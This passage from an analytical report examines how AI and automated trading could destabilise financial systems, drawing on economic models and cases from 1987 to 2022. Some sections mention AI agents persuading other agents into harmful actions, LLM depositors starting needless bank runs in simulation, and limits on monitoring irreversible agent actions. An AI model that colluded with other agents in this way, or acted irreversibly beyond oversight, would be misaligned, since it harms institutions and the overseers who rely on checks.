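### What the model can support

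Danielsson and Uthemann claim that AI amplifies three old weaknesses: leverage, the rush for assets that are easy to sell, and opacity. They do not claim that AI would cause a crisis without these weaknesses. In the speed formula, the threshold never rises above c/b, so a system with strength above c/b survives even if every investor is an AI. A change in c/b can also matter as much as AI does. If staying becomes more expensive and c/b rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold in an all-human market where 60% get out rises from 0.30 to 0.48, almost as much as if AI had replaced everyone.

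The formula has no separate terms for leverage or opacity. Leverage could raise the cost of staying or reduce the system's strength, but the paper doesn't calculate by how much. The model also leaves out prices and the passage of time. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility and to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Both predictions are reasonable, but they come from wider reasoning about markets rather than from the equations.

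Danielsson and Uthemann assume their main inputs rather than measuring them, including the AI share, the cost of staying, the chance that a human gets out and the strength of the financial system. Fu and colleagues provide an early test of the run-or-stay logic by having language models play 15 depositors at a simulated bank. The bank failed in 77% of simulations of the basic version, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed. But Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, and they had no human depositors for comparison. Their result therefore shows that AI depositors can start a needless run, but not that they do so more often than people.

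### Agents that share a model or follow each other

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study a large group of AI agents working for many institutions. They measure the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of periods. Both are Federal Reserve economists, but they stress that the views are their own.

In their main example, each agent loses 0.15 on average from its own mistakes. In 3% of periods, a flaw in the model that all the agents share makes each of them lose another 1. With enough agents, the individual mistakes average out, but the shared flaw does not. It occurs in three of the worst five periods in every hundred, so the average loss per agent over those five periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, however many agents there are. Without the flaw, it would be 0.15.

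Losses grow if agents respond to one another. Suppose each agent's loss includes a fraction r of the other agents' average loss. This multiplies the average loss by 1/(1 − r), so with r = 0.6 the loss in the worst periods rises from 0.75 to about 1.9. If there is no shared flaw, a constant r raises losses by the same factor in every period, so it doesn't make the worst periods any worse relative to the others.

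More surprisingly, using different models would not remove the risk from agents that follow each other more closely under stress. When agents have no model in common, and r is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful, the average loss is about 0.17 overall and 0.29 in the worst 5%. Danielsson and Uthemann see diverse views as a source of stability, but Nagaraj and Lee's result implies that diverse models alone may not be enough. However, Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that agents follow each other more under stress, and say no experiment has tested it.

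They also find a tipping point for failures that spread from agent to agent. If each failing agent brings down fewer than one other on average, the damage stays limited. At an average of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the agents, and at 2, about 80%. A failure can spread through shared passwords and software, or because one agent persuades another to take a harmful action. If the technical links contribute 0.8 and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total of 1.2 puts the group past the tipping point, but someone who checked only the technical links would conclude it was safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the failure by both routes.

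In Nagaraj and Lee's version of wrong-way risk, an attack makes several things worse at once. Suppose that in normal times a harmful action has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1 million. During an attack, the chance rises to 10% and the cost to $10 million, and attacks are under way 10% of the time. Multiplying the average chance by the average cost gives an expected loss of about $36,000, but the correct figure is $109,000 because the high chance and the high cost occur together. Danielsson and Uthemann's version is about misplaced trust, but both versions imply that averages from ordinary times understate the danger.

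In both papers, making each institution safe doesn't make the system safe, and similarity does the most damage under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann's investors run because they expect others to run, so fear alone can bring down a system that would otherwise survive. Nagaraj and Lee's agents follow fixed rules and have no such expectations. Nagaraj and Lee's main loss model also has no prices, borrowing or bank balance sheets, so a bad period for the agents is not necessarily a financial crisis.

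They also disagree about remedies. Danielsson and Uthemann favour a faster official response, while Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't reduce losses from irreversible actions, such as a payment that nobody can take back. However, their proof assumes that monitoring can't stop those actions in time, which is most of its conclusion.

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative. They say the most important ones are the hardest to estimate, because the historical record may contain one failure of a whole group of agents or none at all. The results are sensitive to these numbers. For example, if the shared flaw appeared in 0.3% of periods instead of 3%, the loss in the worst periods of their main example would fall from 0.75 to 0.21.

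## Case evidence: crises and losses in which financial models failed

Five episodes between 1987 and 2012 give some idea of how much damage a flawed or widely shared financial model can do in practice. Theory can describe how such a model might bring down a market, but not how much damage would follow. The episodes are poor evidence of how often models cause harm, because they are famous for having gone wrong and nobody keeps a list of flawed models that caused no harm. Humans designed all five models, so investigators could examine them afterwards and find the faults, which might be impossible with a model designed by AI.

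### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance, which promised gains when share prices rose and limited losses when they fell, though no insurer guaranteed this. A computer model based on the mathematics of options calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose.

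In a simplified version of the rule, a fund worth 100 must never drop below 80. It can lose 20, so it keeps four times that amount, 80, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth 72 and the whole fund 92. It can now lose only 12, so it should hold 48 in shares and must sell 24. This works if the fund can sell in small steps as prices fall. If prices drop by 30% before it can sell anything, the fund is worth 76, which is below its minimum of 80.

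The model depended on somebody being willing to buy at close to the latest price, which was a reasonable assumption for one fund. President Reagan's inquiry into the crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), found that by October 1987 the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Pension fund managers who felt safe had also moved more of their funds' money into shares.

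On Wednesday 14 October, bad trade figures and a proposal to end tax breaks for takeovers started a three-day fall of about 10% in share prices. Under a typical model, a fund had to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after such a fall, which meant sales of at least $12 billion across all the insured funds. By Friday night they had sold less than $4 billion. They had about $8 billion left to sell, almost as much as the New York Stock Exchange's entire turnover on Thursday. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

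Other traders could guess that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. American shares lost about $1 trillion in four trading days, although only 3% of them changed hands. The task force concluded that funds had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since the market could absorb limited selling but not everyone's at once.

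Portfolio insurance did not depend on borrowing, but its rule made funds sell when prices fell, as the leveraged fund did in the earlier fire-sale example. Still, the strategy cannot explain the whole crash. London's market was already down 10% on Monday before New York opened, and shares fell steeply that month in many countries where few funds used the strategy.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

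Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. It used models based on past prices to estimate how far such gaps could widen before they closed.

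The profit on each trade was small, so LTCM borrowed heavily. It had about $4.8 billion of its own money at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, and *Case Studies in Model Failure* puts its portfolio at $125 billion. Those figures imply leverage of about 26, or $3.85 of its own money for every $100 of assets. Suppose LTCM bought a bond for $100 and bet against a near-identical one priced at $101. If the gap closed, it would earn $1. If the gap widened to $3 first, it would lose $2, more than half of the $3.85 it had behind the trade, even though the trade would now look more profitable than before.

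Russia defaulted on some of its government debt on 17 August 1998, and frightened investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily sold assets. The price gaps between these and other assets widened in many markets at once. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how lenders' demands for more collateral then set off a fire sale at the hedge fund LTCM and its imitators. On 21 August, LTCM lost $550 million, about 11% of its January capital.

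*Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) found that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short stretch of history and concentrated its bets. Its trades looked diverse, but most were bets that investors would not all rush into safer assets at once.

LTCM lost more than 90% of its capital, according to the US government's audit office in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of the fund's positions, and of similar positions elsewhere, would threaten already unsettled markets, so it arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to take over the fund with about $3.6 billion of their own money. Nobody knows what would have happened without the rescue, and the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* noted that economists disagreed about the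 nature of systemic risk and even about whether it exists.

### The quantitative funds, August 2007

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds had some of the worst losses in their history. These funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them. The American market rose on the first two days. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", but even one such move would be virtually impossible if returns followed the normal distribution.

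Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy instead. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same opportunities. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed almost four times as much leverage, a ratio of about 8 by their estimate.

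With that leverage, the strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. By simple addition, a fund that kept all its positions would have ended the week down about 2%. If a prudent manager or a nervous lender had insisted on halving the positions on Thursday night, the fund would have lost about 14% over the week.

Khandani and Lo infer from the rebound that someone had sold a large portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The selling pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. They use a thought experiment to show that the quality of the model matters little at such a moment. In it, many funds buy shares with odd serial numbers and bet against those with even ones. The strategy is meaningless, but if one big fund abandons it quickly, all the others lose money.

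The same simulated strategy came through August 1998 almost unharmed while LTCM was failing, because trouble in the bond market did not spread to these funds. By 2007 more money was in the strategy, probably with more leverage, and some firms both ran it and traded bonds. In a follow-up using transaction records, Khandani and Lo (2011) added that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew, starting on 8 August 2007, which was another cause of the losses.

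The models' forecasts about shares may have been sound, since the price moves largely reversed, but their risk estimates were wrong because they were based on a period when the funds' own selling was too small to move prices. This supports Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that similar strategies are dangerous under stress, although the funds' leverage and the identity of the first seller are still guesses.

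### Mortgage CDOs and the Gaussian copula

The value of a CDO depends on how likely its borrowers are to default together. The standard tool for estimating this was the Gaussian copula, which the analyst David Li brought to credit markets in 2000. It gives every borrower an imaginary score from the bell curve, and borrowers default if their score falls below a cutoff. For a default rate of 10%, the cutoff is −1.28. Each score mixes a shared part with an individual one:

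score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z stands for the borrower's own luck. The number ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. At ρ = 0 the defaults are independent, and at ρ = 1 either everyone defaults or nobody does.

The table applies this to the pool of 100 mortgages from *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, in which the senior tranche loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. The average default rate is 10% in every row.

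| Correlation of scores (ρ) | Chance that the senior tranche falls short |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | about 3% |
| 0.20 | about 12% |
| 0.50 | about 16% |

A correlation of 0.05 between defaults is barely noticeable in most data, but it makes a loss to senior investors about forty times more likely than if defaults were independent. Analysts had to estimate this correlation for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) from a short history in which house prices mostly rose.

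Such a history can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose 5% of the borrowers default in nine years out of ten and 55% default in the tenth. The average default rate is still 10%, but the senior tranche fails about one year in ten, as in the earlier housing-slump example. An analyst with data from only the good years would see a 5% default rate and no sign that defaults cluster, and would therefore put the chance of a senior loss at less than one in ten million.

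Banks then made the problem worse by building CDOs out of the tranches of other products. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. They cut each pool into three tranches, then pooled the 40 middle tranches and cut that pool into three. The middle tranche of the resulting CDO earned the top rating, AAA.

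If the true chance of default was 7.5%, the repackaged security's rating fell to the lowest investment grade. At 10%, the security lost half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01%. Repackaging meant that a modest error in one input could cause large losses. By value, 55% of CDOs contained other structured products in 2006, up from 2.6% in 1998.

Some of the rating agencies' mistakes were much cruder. In March 2007 an investment firm asked the agency Fitch what would happen to its mortgage ratings if house prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that its models would break down completely. Moody's later admitted that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of products because of a programming bug.

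Banks, insurers and funds around the world relied on these ratings. Banking rules also let banks hold AAA securities with half the capital required for other relatively safe securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel created by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that leverage at the five largest American investment banks had reached as much as 40 to 1.

Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches of mortgage and similar CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007 fell to junk ratings. An index of medium-rated subprime securities from early 2007 dropped from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 by August 2008. According to the commission, the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006.

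### Did more complex deals do worse?

If complexity helped to hide bad products, the more complex deals should have performed worse without offering buyers a higher return. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) tested this in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, using American mortgage securities issued between 1999 and 2007. They scored each deal by its number of tranches and loan groups, the length of its prospectus, and the number of pages describing the loans and the division of payments. The most complex deal had 68 tranches and a 391-page prospectus supplement.

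By August 2013, about 37% of the AAA securities in the sample had defaulted. A deal one standard deviation more complex than average had a default rate about 6 percentage points higher, a 17% increase. In the published version, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019) put the increase at 18%. Buyers received no extra interest for the added risk of complex deals, so they apparently did not notice it.

One innocent explanation is that weak loans need more elaborate packaging to produce a safe tranche. Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, studied about 40,000 loans to commercial property owners and found that those in complex deals did worse, which fits this explanation and deception equally well. Ghent and colleagues therefore adjusted for the underlying loans' performance, and most of complexity's effect on the securities remained. They suspect that complex rules let cash flow to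 the junior tranches, which the issuers often owned, at the expense of the senior ones.

The sample leaves out CDOs, the most complex products, because data on them were scarce, and complicated deals may have differed from simple ones in ways that nobody measured. Complexity made matters worse, but simple deals also failed in huge numbers. A default rate 6 points lower would still have been about 31%, a disaster for securities that investors thought almost riskless.

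### The London Whale, 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also traded credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies can repay their debts. One trader's positions grew so large that competitors called him the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the portfolio's face value had tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

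In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate that actual losses should rarely exceed. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight. The traders could then keep adding to positions that the limit would have blocked under the old model.

The new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and employees copied figures from one to the next by hand. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that a formula for measuring how much a rate had changed divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the formula gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured change, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

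JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades. Its leverage was about 12, and the loss was around 3% of its own funds. The bank still made a record profit of $21 billion that year. Much of the lost money went to hedge funds on the other side of the trades, so it stayed in the financial system.

The faulty formula was only one cause of the loss. Traders chose the positions, managers ignored other warnings, and some prices in the office's records hid hundreds of millions of dollars of losses. The model mattered because its low risk figure allowed people who wanted to take more risk to do so. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could have found the mistake, but managers under pressure to reduce measured risk had little reason to look.

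### Did the models cause the 2008 crisis?

The headline of journalist Felix Salmon's widely read 2009 article in *Wired* called the Gaussian copula the formula that killed Wall Street. On this view, a model that few executives understood made dangerous products look safe, and the crisis followed when the products turned out not to be. Harari assumes something similar when he compares CDOs to AI-designed products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority put more weight on heavy borrowing, short-term funding, reckless lending, weak regulation and the rating agencies' failures.

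The models best explain where the losses fell. Many of the losses hit institutions that had bought AAA securities because they wanted safety. Investors who knew they were buying risky mortgages would have demanded high interest and kept money in reserve. Coval and colleagues also argue that overvalued CDOs made mortgages cheaper and so helped inflate the housing bubble. If they are right, bad models caused some of the bad lending.

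Critics reply that people knew the models were flawed and used them as cover. In December 2006 a manager at a rating agency hoped in an email that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed specialists who worked with the Gaussian copula and found that many had known its weaknesses for years. Banks kept using it partly because it gave everyone a common language and let traders book profits and earn bonuses early.

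Cynicism is only part of the explanation. Ghent and colleagues cite research finding that subprime executives did not expect house prices to fall much. Investment banks also kept hundreds of billions of dollars of poor loans and unsold CDOs on their own books, which is hard to explain if they knew these assets were bad. Even so, individual employees could profit from the business while it ruined their employer.

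The fact that issuers pay for ratings is also only a partial explanation, because they pay for ratings on ordinary company bonds too, and those failed on a much smaller scale. Bad incentives were more dangerous combined with a fragile model than either would have been alone. CDOs may have differed from company bonds because their ratings depended so heavily on uncertain inputs that a small change could produce the desired grade. Structured products also brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, so the agency had a lot to lose by being strict.

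It is difficult to divide the blame between models and leverage, because a model-based AAA rating allowed a bank to borrow more against its capital. The models were probably the main reason so much risk built up unnoticed, while leverage and short-term funding were probably the main reasons the losses became a worldwide crisis. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) also traces some firms' losses to dangers that risk managers knew their models left out, including the difficulty of selling assets in a crisis and the failure of trading partners.

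People could understand all five models. The copula fits on one line, and JPMorgan's error was in basic arithmetic. Some of the products were much more opaque, and the proof that banks could rig CDOs undetectably suggests that some of this opacity was unavoidable. But in 1987, 1998 and August 2007, people mainly failed to see how many others held similar positions, information that was missing from every firm's model, however easy the model was to understand.

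### Why 2008 became a deep recession

Only one of the five episodes was followed by serious damage to the wider economy that it had helped to cause.

| Episode | Recovery of the market | American economy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | The Dow regained its pre-crash peak in two years | Grew by about 4% in 1988 |
| LTCM, 1998 | American shares regained their July peak by late November | Grew by more than 4% in both 1998 and 1999 |
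| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Prices largely reversed within days | No visible effect from this episode |
| Mortgage CDOs, 2007–08 | The S&P 500 share index took about five and a half years to regain its peak; many CDOs never recovered | Output fell by about 4% and unemployment doubled to 10% |
| London Whale, 2012 | JPMorgan's shares recovered within months | No visible effect |

The size of the initial loss cannot explain why the 2008 crisis did more economic damage than the 1987 crash. Shares lost $1 trillion in October 1987, about a fifth of a year's American output. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund expected worldwide losses of $945 billion on American mortgages and related credit, or about 6% of a year's American output. The estimate nearly tripled over the following year, largely because the crisis itself was causing further losses.

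Who held the assets mattered more. In 1987 households directly owned about 60% of American shares, and pension funds held much of the rest. Most of these owners had not borrowed to buy their shares, so the crash made them poorer but not bankrupt. In 2008 many of the losses fell on firms like Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had $11.8 billion of its own money and $383.6 billion of debts and other liabilities at the end of 2007. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent. It also relied on as much as $70 billion in overnight loans, so its lenders could withdraw their money at any time, like the investors in Danielsson and Uthemann's model.

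Those lenders also had trouble judging which firms were sound, because mortgage securities and CDOs traded rarely and their value depended on models that nobody trusted any longer. The failure of the models helped to cause the run, since a lender that cannot tell a solvent bank from an insolvent one has good reason to withdraw its money from both. Shares, by contrast, trade on an exchange at prices that everyone can see, so buyers can return quickly once a price looks too low. Khandani and Lo think this is a major reason why share prices recovered so fast in August 2007.

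The Federal Reserve's task was easier in 1987 than in 2008. In 1987, brokers and the clearing houses that guarantee trades needed cash for a few days. The Fed's promise to provide it was enough, and no clearing house or major investment bank defaulted. The exchanges introduced circuit breakers afterwards. In 2008, many institutions had permanent losses that emergency loans could not reverse. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers that September then turned a long credit squeeze into a panic.

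Households had also borrowed against their homes, and they still owed the same debts after house prices fell. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that spending dropped most in the American counties where households had borrowed most. Part of the recession would therefore have happened even if every CDO had been rated accurately. A crash in a market where few people have borrowed does not reduce spending in this way.

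Even so, output in the American recession fell by much less than the 10% this report uses as the minimum for an economic collapse. Output in Latvia and Greece did fall by more than 10% in the years after 2008, though both countries had severe debt problems of their own. One of the largest government rescues in history also limited the American fall, which is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if the authorities had not understood what was failing or had lacked the means to respond. Several later reforms made banks hold more capital and rely less on ratings.

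## Case evidence: crashes and losses caused or spread by software

In most of the earlier episodes, people decided whether to act on a model's calculations. Between 2010 and 2025, software traded without waiting for a human decision in a sudden crash of American shares, the near-failure of a large stockbroker and two collapses in cryptocurrency markets. The main programs in these events followed fixed rules that people had written, so the events are weak evidence about AI that adapts. But they show what can go wrong when software acts faster than people can intervene.

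### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes, taking the day's loss to 9% or 10%. They regained most of the sudden drop within about fifteen minutes. Prices had been sliding all day because of worries about Greek government debt, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no news explained the plunge itself.

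It began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length. In New York time, events went as follows:

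- 2:32 p.m. The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it already owned.
- 2:32 to 2:41. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell many times a second, took some of the contracts, and so did longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.
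- 2:41 to 2:44. The high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts and now rapidly sold about 2,000 of them.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
- 2:45:28. Buyers were now offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million. That morning they had been willing to buy about $6 billion worth. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
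- 2:45:33. Trading resumed, the price steadied, and soon afterwards it began to rise.
- 3:08. The E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

The figures for trading between high-frequency firms come from *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official report in the trade publication FOW.

Waddell & Reed's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Tying sales to volume normally keeps a large seller from overwhelming the market, because high volume usually means many buyers. But high-frequency traders can raise volume without any new buyers by passing the same contracts back and forth. If they double it from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program's sales also double, from 2,700 contracts to 5,400.

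The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest while prices were recovering, finishing in about twenty minutes. In an earlier large sale, the same company had used both human traders and programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Some individual share prices swung even more wildly. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, while one trade in Apple was at almost $100,000 a share. After the real buyers and sellers withdrew, orders matched with placeholder quotes that dealers had posted at absurd prices and never expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

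### What the trading accounts showed

Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account was behind every E-mini trade, which outside researchers rarely can. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how large a position it built up, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, those 16 made up about 34% of all trading, and roughly 189 slower market makers made up about 10%.

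High-frequency traders and market makers bought and sold all day, but the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. While prices fell, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than longer-term buyers bought. The fast traders could pass this surplus to one another, but they couldn't hold it until buyers returned. A market can therefore look very liquid on an ordinary day even though a third of its volume comes from firms that will absorb almost none of a large sale.

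Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how the high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings as prices fell, although the slower market makers did change their behaviour. This counts against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or reacted unusually to the fall. They traded roughly as they did every day, which wasn't enough to absorb the selling when one seller wanted to sell twelve times as much as all the intermediaries together would hold.

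High-frequency traders' everyday behaviour may still have made the fall steeper. On the days before the crash, they made about 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best price on offer. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15% for the first 100 afterwards. They were good at taking the last contracts at the old price, leaving slower traders to deal at the new one. They did the same when selling as prices fell. The data cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't show whether these firms were reacting to other traders' cancellations or predicting them.

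In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) describe fast traders passing contracts back and forth until longer-term buyers stepped in. It is less clear why those buyers came back when they did. The timing suggests that the pause helped, since it gave people five seconds to place orders without the price moving. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation in the growing delay in published reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted their data. Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary, and the delay may have been only a symptom of the frantic trading.

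Heavy traffic alone doesn't seem to have caused the flash crash. On 9 August 2011, in a similarly nervous market, the futures exchange handled more messages than on any previous day without a flash crash. A similar but smaller swing occurred in US government debt on 15 October 2014, when the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within twelve minutes without any obvious news.

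### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader from west London. Sarao had used an automated program for spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. His sell orders made other traders believe that many people wanted to sell, so they lowered their prices, and he bought from them at the lower prices. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted making at least $12.8 million this way over about five years.

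The American authorities said he had also contributed to the Flash Crash. According to Fortune (2016), they alleged that he had placed about $200 million of sell orders that day, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and modified them thousands of times before cancelling them. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

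Sarao's admission shows that he moved the price that day, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did. They examined every E-mini order, timed to the nearest thousandth of a second, and found the imbalance that his spoofing would have created, but it was far from the current price. On other days, such distant imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. In their simulation, Waddell & Reed's sale and the nervous market were enough to produce a crash. By the CFTC's own account, Sarao had switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

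Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an indirect effect from the false orders. Some trading programs might have been checking for imbalances in orders far from the market price and withdrawn when they found one. Nobody outside the firms knows, because researchers don't have the programs. If one man's false orders were enough to bring the market down, that would be more worrying than the official explanation, because $200 million of false orders would be much easier to repeat than a $4.1 billion sale.

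### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a mistake in installing software nearly destroyed it. Part of Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The fault built up over nine years:

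1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.
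4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked.
5. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the setting switched on. It started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so never stopped sending orders.

Power Peg received 212 small customer orders that morning. In about 45 minutes it turned them into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost about $460 million.

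Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Staff did not normally read these emails. When trading began, managers saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop new orders. Knight had no kill switch to automatically cancel the program's orders and block new ones.

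The technicians then suspected the new code, so they removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made matters worse, because those servers still had the old code and began to run Power Peg as well.

Five days later, a group of investors rescued Knight by paying $400 million for new shares. Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had caused customers and trading partners to lose confidence, leading to a liquidity crisis that, without the new money, would have threatened its ability to keep operating. Knight merged with a rival the following year.

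The damage to the rest of the market was small. Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks during the 45 minutes, and the price of each moved by more than 10%. But the S&P 500 fell by only 0.3% that day, and customers could send their orders to other brokers. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012) that rules adopted after the Flash Crash had helped to limit the effects.

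Knight's case shows that software can bring down a firm even when people could understand it given more time. A programmer could probably have found the fault in Power Peg in an afternoon, but Knight's staff had 45 minutes, during which the firm was losing around $10 million a minute, and they guessed wrong. "Opaque" in Harari's scenario therefore only has to mean that people can't understand the software quickly enough to stop the damage.

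Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set prices in the real market and lost almost $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system, but according to the SEC it didn't consider whether its other systems could make similar errors.

### Terra, May 2022

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Some blockchains also run programs that lend, exchange or create tokens automatically. This makes crypto the closest thing to a financial system run by software. It mostly lacks the deposit insurance and central bank loans that calm bank runs.

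Terra was the third-largest such system, after Bitcoin and Ethereum. Its main product was UST, a stablecoin, which is a token designed to keep a constant value. UST's was $1. A program kept UST at that price by letting anyone exchange one UST for $1 worth of newly created Luna, a second token, or the reverse. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna and sell the Luna for a profit of 2 cents. These purchases would push UST back towards $1.

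The program was vulnerable because it paid in Luna, whose price could also fall. At $80 per Luna, roughly its price in early May 2022, redeeming one UST created 0.0125 Luna. At $1 it created one, and at one cent it created 100. The new tokens pushed the price down, so the next redemption created more of them.

The program can redeem UST this way only while the amount redeemed is worth less than all Luna combined. Suppose investors value all Luna together at $5 billion, however many tokens exist. To redeem $1 billion of UST, the program must create enough tokens to make up a fifth of all Luna. To redeem $4 billion, it must create enough to make up four-fifths. To redeem $5 billion, the new tokens would have to make up the entire supply, which is impossible while anyone still holds old ones.

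In early May, Luna was worth about $28 billion, more than the roughly $18 billion of UST it was supposed to back. But much of Luna's value came from the expectation that people would keep using UST. A run on UST therefore destroyed the asset meant to pay for the redemptions, which is wrong-way risk in its original banking sense.

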